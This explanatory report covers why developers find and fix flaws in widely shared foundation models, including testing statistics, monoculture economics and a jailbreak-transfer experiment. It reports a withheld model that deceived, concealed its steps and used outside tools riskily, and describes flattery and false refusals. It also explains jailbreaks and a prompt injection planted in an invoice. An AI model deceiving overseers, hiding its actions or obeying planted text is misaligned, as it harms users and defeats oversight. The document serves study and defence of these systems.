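# Why Developers Find and Fix Vulnerabilities in Widely Deployed Foundation Models

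## Foundation models, their spread, and what counts as a vulnerability

A foundation model is an AI model that a developer trains once on very broad data and that many people then adapt or simply use for different tasks. The best known are large language models, which take in text and produce text, such as OpenAI's GPT models (which run ChatGPT), Anthropic's Claude, and Google's Gemini. The name comes from *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a report by the Center for Research on Foundation Models at Stanford University. The Center chose the word "foundation" because so much depends on these models and because they are incomplete until someone applies them to a particular use.

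*Picking on the Same Person* (2022) explains that so many products share so few foundation models because training one costs so much that the developer has to spread the expense over many uses. Products that use a shared model inherit its defects, so a flaw in the model matters more than the same flaw in a program with a single owner. Developers call such a flaw a vulnerability when it gives people a repeatable way to make a model or product do something its developer meant to prevent. A safeguard is anything developers add to prevent harmful behaviour, such as extra training, filters or limits on access.

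### How a model reaches its users

Development starts with the main training run. The developer collects an enormous amount of text, filters it, and has a computer adjust the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) until the model predicts the next piece of text well. The result is a base model, which continues text and does little else. Given the question "What is the interest rate on a savings account?", a base model may well produce three more questions, as if continuing a list.

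Post-training turns the pretrained model into one that people can talk to. The developer trains it on example conversations, and then on human judgments about which of several answers is best. Much of how the model responds, including what it refuses, comes from this stage. In *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out that the preferences of the annotators who make these judgments guide the model, and that managers and clients often decide which values the annotators should apply.

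The developer can then release the model in several ways. It can run the model as a hosted service, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. It can also sell access through a programming interface (an API), which lets another company's software send text to the developer's servers and receive the model's reply. Other firms build downstream products on that interface. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it has over a million business customers using ChatGPT* gives two examples from late 2025. The job site Indeed uses OpenAI's interface in a feature that invites people to apply for jobs, and the home-improvement chain Lowe's has given staff in more than 1,700 stores an assistant that runs on OpenAI's models. Lastly, some developers publish the model's weights, which lets anyone with the hardware run and alter the model.

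*Foundation models in brief* (2022) describes two basic ways a firm can adapt a model. The firm can fine-tune the model, which means training it a little more on a modest set of labelled examples, or it can leave the weights unchanged and describe the task in a prompt.

### One model inside a bank

A bank that wants a chatbot to answer customers' questions will probably rent a model instead of training one. It then writes standing instructions for the model (a system prompt), connects it to the bank's documents and puts it in the bank's app. Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, trace a customer-service chatbot along this kind of chain, in which one organisation provides the model, another hosts it and a third adds knowledge and safeguards. A flaw can enter at any layer, whether that layer adds information, changes the model's behaviour,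 brings in details about the user, blocks things or only reformats the answer.

| Layer | Who controls it | How a flaw could enter |
|---|---|---|
| Main training run | Model developer | The training text contains false statements about banking, and the model repeats them |
| Post-training | Model developer | Annotators favour agreeable answers, so the model learns to agree |
| Hosting | Developer or cloud company | The host compresses the model to save money, and some answers change |
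| System prompt | Bank | Two instructions conflict: "be brief" and "always state the full terms" |
| Documents and account tools | Bank and its suppliers | The chatbot retrieves last year's rate sheet |
| Filters | Bank or a vendor | A filter against investment advice blocks a question about a shared account |
| Customer's settings | Customer | A stored preference for short answers removes a warning about fees |
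| Display | Bank's app team | The app cuts off the last line of a long reply |

The faults are harder to separate than the table suggests. To illustrate their argument, Neumann and Singh construct a case in which an employee tells a workplace support chatbot that he feels overwhelmed. A database supplies his recent messages about deadlines and late nights, and a separate service classifies the case as a crisis. The model receives a crisis plan and writes a response to match, and the company ends up with a formal report about him, though he was only having a bad afternoon. All of this could happen without any component failing. The mechanism is easy to recognise, but a constructed example doesn't show how common such cases are.

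They borrow a comparison from earlier work on AI supply chains between a salad, whose ingredients can be taken out one by one, and a blended soup, whose ingredients can't. Each company also sees only the layers it runs. If the chatbot quotes a wrong interest rate, the bank can inspect its rate sheet and system prompt but not the model's training, while the developer knows the training but has never seen the rate sheet. Publishing the weights only partly helps, because the software another firm wraps around an open model can stay hidden.

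### How many people and firms use the models

ChatGPT has more than 1.2 billion weekly users and over 100 million paying users, according to a December 2, 2026 OpenAI briefing reported in Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). It had 100 million weekly users in November 2023 and 800 million in October 2025, according to OpenAI's public figures, collected by the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026). OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), which uses data from individual plans, reports that people also use ChatGPT more often and for a wider range of tasks over time.

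These figures are OpenAI's own counts of its customers, and nobody outside the company can check them. They also leave out people who use an OpenAI model through another company's product, such as the staff at Lowe's. Google and Meta each claim about a billion users for their assistants, but they count monthly users, so their totals can't be compared directly with OpenAI's.

Public data on firms' AI use are available from the US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which goes to about 200,000 businesses every two weeks. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultant's tabulation of the results, reports that 25.0% of US employer firms used AI in the two weeks ending November 1, 2026, up from 17.3% in the period ending November 16, 2025.

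Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services". It now asks about use in any business function, and many more firms say yes. Simon Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, found a second change. Following an executive order, the questionnaire has used the term "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)" since October 19, 2026. The share of businesses reporting AI use was 24.6% in the last survey before that change and 24.2% in the first one after it. The new name does not seem to have confused many respondents, though two surveys are weak evidence.

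Most firms are small, and large firms are more likely to use AI, so the share of firms using AI understates the share of people who work at one that does. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census Bureau working paper, reports that 18% of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees. By October 2026, about 41% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, according to Willison's average of six surveys. The rate is also above average in finance and insurance, the sector that includes banks. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports 33.9% for that sector in the spring of 2026, compared with 19.8% nationally.

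Other surveys give much higher figures. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and found that 69% of the firms were using AI. They questioned different people in different countries, so the results conflict less than they seem to. The same executives used AI for an average of only an hour and a half a week, which suggests that a firm can answer "yes" with very little use. The Census figure of a quarter of US firms is a fair estimate for AI of some kind, but only a rough one for foundation models. For most of 2026 the Bureau's examples of AI included machine learning and voice recognition in general, so a firm with only an old forecasting program could answer yes.

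### Four kinds of flaw

Three kinds of flaw arise in the model's own behaviour, and the fourth in the ordinary software around it. The bank's chatbot can show all four.

A jailbreak is a user input that gets a model to produce something its safeguards should withhold. For example, a bank might tell its chatbot never to recommend particular shares, and a customer might keep rewording the request until the chatbot names one. The customer is the attacker here, even if they only want a stock tip. Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks, which work across a wide range of forbidden requests.

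In a prompt injection, someone other than the user plants an instruction in material that the model will read, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows it. For example, a bank customer might upload a furniture shop's invoice to the bank's chatbot and ask what it says. The invoice contains a line telling AI systems to praise sofas, and the summary ends with that praise. The customer did nothing wrong and may never learn where the praise came from. What an injection can do depends on what the model has permission to do. Mediasat reports that OpenAI's personal agents, which the company calls dots, watch a user's email and calendar, browse websites, sign in to accounts with the user's permission and pay for purchases that the user confirms. An injection could do much more through one of these agents than through a chatbot that only writes summaries.

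Unprompted bad behaviour occurs without an attacker. A chatbot may call a customer's plan to keep all her savings in cash under the bed a thoughtful strategy, or confidently give another customer invented Sunday opening hours. OpenAI has reported progress on both flattery and false claims. According to Asianet Newsable's *ChatGPT Tops 1B Weekly Users As OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.6*, responses with factual errors fell by roughly 68% between an earlier model and an updated GPT-5.6 Sol in the company's internal tests on financial, medical and legal questions, and the new model more often corrects a user where agreement would mislead. The 68% is a relative reduction, so the remaining error rate depends on the earlier one. If 10 answers in 100 contained an error before, about 3 in 100 still do, and if the old rate was 1 in 100, the new rate is about 3 in 1,000.

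The last kind is the familiar software bug. The bank's app reads dates in the American order, so a payment due on 4 March appears as due on 3 April, even though the model may have output the correct date.

Whether a behavior counts as a flaw depends partly on whose intentions it is judged against. If a bank's chatbot tells a customer that a rival offers a cheaper mortgage, the developer of the underlying model may think the answer is excellent, but the bank will not. The answer is then a flaw in the bank's product but not in the model, so the developer has no reason to retrain the model.

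### Why the first three are harder to repair

An engineer can reproduce the date bug, find the line of code that reads the date, correct it and confirm that the right date appears. Flaws in a model's behaviour are harder to fix this way, partly because they are probabilistic. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and the system draws one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The same question can therefore get a good answer on one attempt and a bad one on another.

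A query's elicitation probability is the chance that sampling one response to it produces a given unwanted behaviour. If that probability is *p*, the chance of seeing the behaviour at least once in *n* independent tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 1 in 10,000, a tester who runs the query 1,000 times has a little under a 10% chance of seeing the failure, but if customers send the query a million times, the failure will occur about 100 times. Engineers can set a system to always choose the most probable text, which removes most of the randomness for any one query, but customers word their questions in many different ways, and a small change in wording can still change the answer.

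Developers also can't look for a faulty line of code, because the chatbot's tendency to flatter is spread across a vast number of weights that no programmer wrote by hand. Neumann and Singh note a further difficulty, which is that a customer's message may reach the model together with stored preferences, the application developer's instructions and the platform's own rules, making it hard to tell which of these affected the result.

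A fix may also move the problem elsewhere. Retraining changes weights that the model also uses for every other task. If the developer trains the model to stop naming shares, it may stop when requests are worded like the training examples but still name shares when they are worded differently, or it may decline to explain what a share is. Declining to explain is a false refusal, in which a safeguard blocks a harmless request, and to the customer it looks like another fault.

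Vulnerabilities in foundation models differ from software bugs in degree. Large programs also have intermittent bugs, and fixing one bug can cause another, but the cause of a software bug is somewhere in the code, and a patient reader can find it. Prompt injection involves both the model and ordinary software. Whether the model follows planted text is probabilistic, but the permission that makes this dangerous is a software setting. A bank worried about planted text moving money can remove the chatbot's access to payments, and that fix works every time.

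### The stages of safety work

Nobody can certify a model by reading it, so developers test it, decide on release, monitor it in use, fix the problems they find and test again. Some safety work comes earlier, when developers choose training data and during post-training. Ziems and colleagues argue that developers should attend to human concerns at every stage, from data sourcing to long-term maintenance.

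Testers ask the system ordinary questions and count the false or flattering answers. They also do red teaming, in which they try to make the system fail. Since one attempt proves little, they repeat an attack and report the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the forbidden behaviour. Neumann and Singh complain that auditors mostly examine the model in isolation or treat the finished application as a black box. In the bank's case, testing the model alone would miss the outdated rate sheet, while testing the whole chatbot would catch the wrong rate but not show where it came from.

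The developer then has to decide whether the results are good enough, and for which users. It can release the model to everyone, limit access, add safeguards first, or hold the model back. In late September 2026 OpenAI dropped the planned launch of GPT-6.1 Astra. TVN24's *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia*, a Polish report relaying the *Wall Street Journal*, says this was because the model strayed too often from its instructions, tended to deceive, did not always disclose the steps it took and sometimes turned to outside tools even when that was risky. No attacker prompted this behaviour. OpenAI instead released GPT-6.1 Sol, a much cheaper model that followed instructions better and, by the same account, was almost as advanced.

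After release, the developer uses users' complaints, researchers' reports and automated checks on conversations to look for failures that the tests missed. ChatGPT has so many users that even a very rare failure will reach somebody. Fixes range from adding a sentence to a system prompt, which a company using the model can do in an afternoon, to retraining, which requires access to the weights. The developer can update a hosted model for everyone at once, but a downloaded copy stays the same until its owner replaces it.

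After a fix, the developer has to test the model again, and for more than the failure that prompted the fix. The developer rewords the old attacks to see whether the flaw still appears in another form, and runs harmless requests to count false refusals. The bank has to do the same testing whenever the developer updates the model underneath its chatbot, even if the bank has changed nothing.

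## Theory: why wide use raises the cost of a flaw, and who pays to fix it

Testing, repairing and retesting a model costs money. The usual argument for spending that money on foundation models is that so many people use them. This argument combines three claims. First, at a constant failure rate, more use means more failures. Second, when many products share a component, a fault in it can affect them all at once. Third, the more people use a system, the more an attacker can gain from a flaw in it.

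Ten rival models with 100 million users each would produce as many failures as a single model with a billion users, if they all failed at the same rate. But the ten would be less likely to fail on the same day, and an attacker would have to find a way into ten systems instead of one to reach all the users.

### More use, more failures

Suppose the chance *p* that a model gives a dangerous answer to a randomly chosen query is 1 in 10 million. The chance of at least one dangerous answer in *n* different queries is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, the same formula as for repeating a single query. The expected number of dangerous answers is *n* times *p*.

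| Queries | Chance of at least one failure | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.001 |
| 1 million | 9.5% | 0.1 |
| 10 million | 63% | 1 |
| 1 billion | practically 100% | 100 |

If a model answers one query in 10 million dangerously, a developer who runs 10,000 tests will almost certainly see nothing wrong, but a billion public queries will produce about 100 dangerous answers. ChatGPT would receive more than a billion queries in a week if each of its 1.2 billion weekly users asked one question.

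The developer doesn't know *p* and has to infer it from the tests. If *n* tests produce no failures, the highest failure rate consistent with that result, at the usual 95% confidence level, is the *p* for which (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. For large *n* this is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. So 10,000 clean tests rule out only failure rates above roughly 1 in 3,300. A model at that limit would fail about 300,000 times in a billion queries. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10 million, the developer would need about 30 million clean tests, and a person or a program would have to check every answer.

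Even that calculation assumes that the tests resemble what people will ask. Testing a bank's chatbot with ten thousand questions about savings rates reveals little about how it treats a customer in debt. However, 3/*n* is an upper limit, so the true rate may be far lower.

A customer who asks one question runs the same risk whether she is the model's only user or one of a billion, and the model's benefits grow with its use too. But wide use raises the return on a repair. Retraining a model costs about the same however many people use it, so a repair that would be too expensive to justify for a thousand users can be cheap per user for a billion.

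### When products fail together

If 100 banks each run a chatbot with a 1% chance of a serious fault each year, an average of one bank a year will have a fault, whether the banks built their chatbots separately or all rent the same model. If they built them separately and the faults are independent, the chance that ten or more banks have a fault in the same year is less than 1 in 10 million. If they all rent the same model and the fault lies in the model, each year there is a 1% chance that every bank has the fault and a 99% chance that none does.

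Sharing is therefore worse only if losses grow faster than the number of failures, which they often do. When one bank's chatbot breaks down, its customers phone the branch and the staff cope, but when 100 break down together, the phone lines jam and nobody has a working alternative to switch to. If the chatbots only give the wrong Sunday opening hours, though, a hundred mistakes at once are probably a hundred times as bad as one.

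Stanford's *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* contains the best-known version of this argument. The researchers use the term homogenization for the growing reuse of the same methods and models across tasks. Machine learning allowed one learning algorithm to serve many tasks, deep learning (from about 2010) allowed one network design to do so, and with foundation models developers began to share the trained model itself. By 2021, almost all of the best language systems were adaptations of a handful of models, such as Google's BERT, and the Stanford group warned that this "creates single points of failure". They saw a particular danger in combining homogenization with emergence, meaning that a model's behaviour arises from training rather than explicit design. Many products then depend on one component whose flaws nobody can list in advance.

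The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes the same argument about models now used in healthcare, finance and education, and adds that separately developed models may share vulnerabilities because they come to process information in similar ways. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) suggests this might happen because developers train on much of the same text and may train new models on the output of existing ones. Models from five developers could therefore be much less varied than they seem, although only experiments can show how much their flaws overlap.

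The Stanford group also writes that adapted models "blindly" inherit the flaws of the model beneath them, which is too strong as a general rule. One bank's filter may catch a bad answer that another bank's chatbot passes on. A shared flaw could cause any product built on the model to fail, but how many do depends partly on the filters and other software around the model.

### Harm from sharing when nothing breaks

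Writers on computer security have long compared shared software to a monoculture, a field of identical crops that a single disease can destroy. The comparison implies that everyone does better with the best available system until a shock arrives. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that sharing a system can do harm even without a shock.

Kleinberg and Raghavan imagine two firms, each hiring one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own recruiters or with an algorithm that one vendor sells to both. The algorithm is more accurate than either firm's recruiters, but it gives both firms the same list, including the same mistakes. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest candidate on its list who is still available. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under two fairly natural conditions on the errors,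 there is always some level of accuracy at which each firm does best by choosing the algorithm, whatever its rival does, yet both would hire better people if neither used it.

An example with three candidates, worth 10, 5 and 0 to an employer, illustrates the result. Ranking errors follow the Mallows model, one of the error patterns that Kleinberg and Raghavan consider. In this model, a ranking's probability is multiplied by a fixed factor, below 1, for each swap of neighbouring candidates needed to reach it from the true order. A firm's own recruiters have a factor of 0.5 and put the best candidate first 57% of the time. The algorithm has a factor of 0.46 and does so 60% of the time. The table gives the expected value of a firm's hire.

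| | Rival uses its own recruiters | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm uses its own recruiters** | 6.21 | 6.14 |
| **Firm uses the algorithm** | 6.38 | 6.18 |

The algorithm gives a firm the higher value in both columns, so both firms adopt it and end up with 6.18 each, less than the 6.21 they would each get if both relied on their own recruiters. The loss falls on whichever firm hires second. If it uses the same list as its rival, it gets the second name on that list, worth 5.00 on average. When both firms use their own recruiters, the second firm's independent ranking may pick up a good candidate the first one missed, and the second hire is worth 5.27.

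The loss in this example is only about half a percent, and a good enough algorithm would eliminate it. A perfect one would give the two firms the best two candidates, for an average of 7.5. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that harmful cases exist but don't show that they are common or large. A later paper, *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), analyzes a hiring market and puts an upper limit on the welfare it can lose. The paper concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk there, but leaves several other models of monoculture for future work.

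Both analyses also depend on competition for something scarce. They apply to two banks that use the same model to choose which borrowers to accept, but not to two banks that use it to explain mortgages, because one customer's explanation takes nothing away from another's. The average loss can also be small when one person's loss is large. Kleinberg and Raghavan note that every employer may reject an applicant whom the shared algorithm rates poorly, a harm that their sum of employers' gains leaves out.

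### One repair for everyone

One could reply that a shared model is easier to fix. If 100 banks each had their own model, 100 teams would have to find and repair the same kind of fault, and some never would. With a shared model, one team can do it for all of them. The Stanford group also makes this point, describing homogenization as a source of leverage because any improvement to a foundation model can immediately benefit everything built on it.

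Steinhardt's *On The Risks of Emergent Behavior in Foundation Models*, a response to the Stanford report, argues that homogenization slows change instead. Developers derive their models from enormous collections of text and images that they can't easily replace, and he observes that even well-known faults such as harmful stereotypes had not been fixed. By the time a problem becomes obvious, much of society may depend on the system, and Steinhardt compares fixing it then to repairing a rocket after take-off. He also worries that large institutions often need years or decades to respond to a new technology, while he estimates that a new capability takes six months to five years to go from first signs to being everywhere.

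Which of them is right depends on the repair. The reply is convincing when a developer hosts its model and can fix the flaw by adding a filter or cutting off access to a tool, since it can do either for every customer in a day. But if the flaw is a tendency that comes from the training text, the developer may have to retrain the model, and every bank that has built its product around the old behaviour then has to test again. Steinhardt's examples come from the period of GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020. Developers have since become much quicker at replacing hosted models, but a new model trained on mostly the same text may well have the same fault.

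Owners of downloaded copies can be slow to install a fix. Microsoft released a patch for a critical Windows flaw on 14 March 2017, and two months later the WannaCry attack still hit more than 200,000 computers in over 150 countries.

Central updates also carry a risk, because a bad update reaches everybody as fast as a good one. After a global computer outage, the security researcher Geer argued in Lawfare that cascading failures are unavoidable once any technology becomes universal. He thinks engineers should aim above all to prevent silent failures, since nobody can limit damage they don't know about. That standard is hard to meet for a foundation model. People notice an outage quickly, but a chatbot can flatter its customers slightly too much for months before anyone notices.

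### What a flaw is worth to an attacker

An attacker can spread the cost of finding a working attack over every victim. Suppose a new prompt injection against a personal assistant costs $100,000 to develop and earns the attacker an average of a tenth of a cent per user. With 10 million users, the attack brings in $10,000 and isn't worth developing, but with a billion users it brings in $1 million.

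*CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) made this argument about Microsoft, whose near-monopoly, it said, "itself magnifies security risk". Three years later, eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* called the report prescient in many ways, since Microsoft had become a huge target for hackers. That history fits the theory but is weak evidence for it, because Windows differed from its rivals in design as well as popularity, and the effects of the two are hard to separate.

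For foundation models, the argument applies much better to some attacks than to others. A prompt injection on a web page can affect anyone whose assistant reads the page, so its value rises with the number of users. Someone who uses a jailbreak to get forbidden instructions needs only their own account and gains nothing from the model's other users, although more people probably trade jailbreaks for a popular model. The value of a jailbreak depends mostly on what the model can do, so a very capable model with few users could be just as attractive as a popular one.

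*The Economics of Information Security*, a survey by Anderson and Moore, describes a dispute over whether looking for flaws is worthwhile. The security researcher Eric Rescorla argued that if a program contains a great many hidden flaws, removing one hardly affects an attacker's chance of finding another. Publishing a patch may even help attackers, who can study it to find the flaw it fixes. On this argument, finding flaws helps only if attackers would otherwise have found the same ones. Andy Ozment later found that people did tend to rediscover the same vulnerabilities in FreeBSD, a widely used operating system. With Stuart Schechter, he also found that the rate of newly disclosed flaws in the unchanged core of the system fell over six years, so the supply of flaws there was apparently finite. A language model accepts an unlimited variety of wordings, so we can't assume that the FreeBSD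 result applies to jailbreaks. If a fix stops only the exact wording that testers found, it hardly affects an attacker's chance of finding another, as Rescorla argued about software flaws.

### Who pays

A repair can be worth its cost to society but not to the developer. Let *F* be the cost of the repair, *N* the number of users, *l* the average loss the repair would prevent per user, and *s* the share of that loss the developer bears through refunds, lawsuits, lost customers and damage to its reputation. Society gains if *N·l* is greater than *F*. A developer that considers only its own money pays for the repair if *s·N·l* is greater than *F*.

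A repair that costs $5 million and saves each of a billion users two cents prevents $20 million of losses, a net gain to society of $15 million. A developer that bears 10% of those losses would save only $2 million, so it does not pay for the repair. It would have to bear 25% to break even. Laws, liability rules and the loss of customers can all raise the developer's share.

User growth alone can eventually give the developer a financial reason to repair the flaw, but only slowly. At a loss of two cents per user, the repair becomes worthwhile for society at 250 million users. For a developer that bears 10% of the losses, it becomes worthwhile at 2.5 billion. Between those numbers, the public would benefit from a repair that the developer has no financial reason to make. Each additional user strengthens the developer's incentive, but adds ten times as much to the public's interest in the repair.

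The inequality treats the repair as a one-time cost, which is more accurate for a date bug than for a filter. Suppose the filter also refuses some harmless requests, which costs users half a cent each on average, and the developer bears half of that because annoyed customers go elsewhere. Per user, the developer now saves 0.2 cents of harm and loses 0.25 cents of business. The filter therefore loses the developer money however many users there are, though society still gains $10 million. False refusals soon lose developers business, while much of the harm that a safeguard prevents would have fallen on strangers.

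Anderson and Moore write that systems tend to fail when the person guarding them is not the person who suffers from the failure. Their main example is cash machine fraud. American banks generally had to refund a customer who disputed a card transaction, unless they could show that the customer was cheating. British banks could usually avoid paying by insisting that their machines were secure and the customer must be mistaken or lying. Yet the British banks spent more on security and also suffered more fraud. Anderson and Moore attribute this to moral hazard, because bank staff knew that complaints would not be taken seriously and became careless. A comparison of two countries can't rule out other causes, but it suggests that *s* affects how well a company spends its safety budget as well as how much it spends.

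Customers could make up the difference by paying more for safer products only if they could tell which products are safer, and they usually can't. Anderson and Moore borrow the economist George Akerlof's example of a town with 50 good used cars worth $2,000 each and 50 bad ones worth $1,000. Only the sellers know which are which, so buyers won't pay more than the average, $1,500. At that price nobody sells a good car, and the market fills up with bad ones. Software buyers are in the same position, and sometimes the vendor doesn't know how secure its product is either. A bank choosing between two foundation models can compare their prices in a minute, but the 3/*n* rule implies that it would need an enormous number of tests to compare how rarely they fail.

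Insurance might help, because insurers could charge careless developers more, which would give them a reason to take care. But insurers rely on claims arriving a few at a time, and a flaw in a shared system produces them all at once. Anderson and Moore doubted that even Microsoft could have bought cover if the law had made it liable for the flaws in its software. Correlated failures, which make a shared model dangerous, also make it hard to insure. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) concludes that market forces can't adequately deal with these systemic risks and that regulators should step in.

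### Why a larger market can favour an early release

Software vendors often profit by leaving repairs until after release. According to Anderson and Moore, customers reward the vendor that is first to market or adds features, so it is rational to "ship it Tuesday and get it right by version 3." *Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2006) presents an economic model of this decision, in which a patch, like the software itself, costs money to write and almost nothing to copy. The more customers a vendor has, the less the patch costs per customer, so it becomes more attractive to release a product early with more bugs and fix them later.

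Suppose, to simplify, that an early release earns the vendor an extra $1 per customer, the bugs cost it 60 cents per customer until the patch arrives, and the patch costs $2 million to write. With a million customers, the vendor gains $400,000 before paying for the patch, so releasing early loses it $1.6 million. With 10 million customers, it gains $4 million before paying for the patch and comes out $2 million ahead. Arora and colleagues find no such effect of market size for physical goods, where the manufacturer has to repair every item separately.

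The fixed cost that makes repairs worthwhile for a widely used product also makes it profitable to release the product with known faults. A large vendor can therefore be both quicker to release a flawed product and more diligent about patching it afterwards. Arora and colleagues predict both behaviours for a software monopolist, compared with a monopolist that sells physical goods at similar costs.

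They conclude that a monopolist releases software later than would be best for society, and with fewer bugs, presumably because it charges high prices, sells to fewer people and so has less reason to hurry. Customers would rather have had the imperfect product sooner. An earlier version, which Arora, Caulkins and Telang (2003) published under the same title, adds competition. The firm whose product is worth more to customers then releases earlier than a monopolist would and with more bugs, but invests more in patches. Competition among AI developers might therefore bring flawed models to market sooner. By contrast, *Screening in digital monopolies* (Dall’Ara and Sartori, 2026), which makes different assumptions, finds that a monopolist invests too little in its best digital product when it can degrade that product at no cost to make cheaper versions.

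Vendors' actual behaviour gives some support to the idea that competition matters. *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities* (Arora, Forman and colleagues, 2010) measured how long different vendors took to patch a flaw their products shared. It found evidence that patching times were affected by direct rivals, and also by vendors in other markets whose products had the same flaw. The second effect is relevant to foundation models because businesses in different markets, such as a bank and a furniture shop, may well discover the same flaw in a model they both rent.

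Most foundation models reach users as hosted services, so the vendor runs the software and bears more of the losses when it fails. *Patching the Cloud*, an economic analysis of hosted software, finds that a hosted vendor does best by releasing earlier, with more defects, and patching a smaller proportion of them than a vendor whose customers run the software themselves. The hosted vendor still earns more profit. This result runs against the inequality, by which a vendor that bears more of the losses should make more repairs. Hosting also changes other parts of the business, so the result doesn't refute the inequality, but it is a reason not to assume that a developer with more at stake will always release a product with fewer defects. Fewer defects aren't always better in this analysis either, because the hosted vendor may remove more of them than is efficient for society.

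These patching models describe ordinary software, in which a patch removes a bug. Patches for foundation models are less reliable, and no patch can undo harm that has already happened. Both facts weaken the case for releasing first and fixing later. Waiting for a patch does little harm if a fault merely annoys people, but a cheap patch in the second month is of little use if the fault helps someone do serious damage on the first day.

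### Dividing the work between developer and customer

Companies that use a model can also pay to deal with its flaws. A bank that rents one, for example, can add filters, test the finished chatbot or refuse to use the model. If 1,000 companies each had to spend $50,000 on a filter against a flaw that the developer could remove for $5 million, together they would spend ten times as much as the developer. Anderson and Moore cite a long-standing legal principle that the party best able to manage a risk should be liable for it. In this case that would be the developer, but if the problem were an outdated rate sheet in the bank's chatbot, it would be the bank.

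Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Games*, study how a general-purpose developer and a downstream firm divide effort when neither controls the other. The two companies first bargain over how to share the revenue. The developer then invests in the technology, and the downstream firm decides how much to add. They find that downstream firms fall into three groups: some contribute work, some sell the technology unchanged, and some decline the deal. This first analysis concerns performance in general.

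A second paper by Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025), applies the same game to safety. In the simplest version, revenue rises in proportion to the safety of the finished product, and each company's cost rises with the square of the safety it adds, so each further improvement costs more than the last. Suppose the two companies share revenue equally and all the constants are 1. If the developer brings the product to safety level *a* and the bank raises it to *b*, the developer earns *b*/2 − *a*² and the bank earns *b*/2 − (*b* − *a*)². The developer does best with *a* = 0.25, and the bank then adds another 0.25. The product reaches a safety level of 0.50, and each company earns 0.1875.

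Now a regulator requires the bank, and only the bank, to reach at least 0.49, slightly below the product's current safety level. Because the developer knows that the bank must reach 0.49 whatever happens, it cuts its own safety work to zero and earns 0.245. The bank does all the work and earns about 0.005, just enough to stay in the market. Safety falls from 0.50 to 0.49. The worked case in the paper lets the companies renegotiate their shares and also ends at 0.49, though there the developer keeps doing about half the work and takes most of the revenue. Laufer and colleagues prove that, in this version of the game, there is always some weak requirement on the downstream firm alone that reduces safety, as long as both companies receive some of the revenue. A requirement cannot reduce safety if it is at or above the level the companies would have reached by themselves.

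Requirements on both companies work much better. If the developer must reach 0.5 and the bank must reach 1, safety doubles to 1 and each company earns 0.25, more than it earned without any rule. A simple promise would not achieve this, because once the developer has done its part, the bank gains by adding less than it agreed to. The developer expects this and invests less in the first place. A binding rule prevents the bank from doing less than it agreed to, which may be one reason AI companies sometimes ask for regulation.

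The drop from 0.50 to 0.49 is small, and the proof shows only the direction of the change, not its likely size. A more serious limitation is the assumption that revenue rises with safety, which implies that buyers can see how safe a product is. The used-car argument suggests that they often can't. If they can't, neither company has much reason to invest in safety voluntarily, so even a weak requirement on the bank would help, provided the chatbot earned enough from its other qualities to cover the cost. The backfiring result matters most in markets where buyers already reward safety to some extent, because a developer has voluntary effort to withdraw only in those markets.

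## Controlled experiments: do related models share the same flaws?

The danger of sharing a model depends on how often related models fail on the same inputs. Banks that rent one hosted model share all its flaws, except where their own filters catch them. The overlap in flaws is less obvious when each bank fine-tunes its own copy of a downloaded base model, or when the banks rent from different developers. Researchers can measure this overlap by giving the same inputs to many models whose ancestry they know.

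### The 150-model experiment

Two models trained on the same text, with the same safety training, can still end up with different weights, because training starts from random weights and goes through the text in a random order. A number called the seed determines both. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a second training run on the same text produces a model that breaks on the same jailbreaks.

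They used base models from DataDecide, a public collection that covers 25 data recipes, each a different way of selecting and filtering training text. They took three pretraining runs with different seeds for each recipe, for a total of 75 base models of about a billion weights each. They put every base model through the same safety post-training twice, changing only the order of the examples, which produced 150 models. They gave every model 3,212 jailbreak prompts and collected 20 responses to each, about 9.6 million responses in all.

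A separate model judged whether each response was a refusal. If a model refuses a prompt 5 times out of 20, its non-refusal rate on that prompt is 75%. Each model has one such rate per prompt, and Chang and colleagues calculated the correlation between each pair of models' rates. A correlation of 1 means that the rates rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship. Twenty responses give only a rough estimate of each rate, which would make even identical models look a little different, so Chang and colleagues corrected for that noise.

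| What the two models share | Correlation | Reliable jailbreaks that carry over | Leads of 10–20 points that reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run (new post-training seed) | 0.984 | 75.0% | 2.2% |
| The same data (new pretraining run) | 0.811 | 60.9% | 25.3% |
| Neither the run nor the data | 0.779 | 58.7% | 26.6% |

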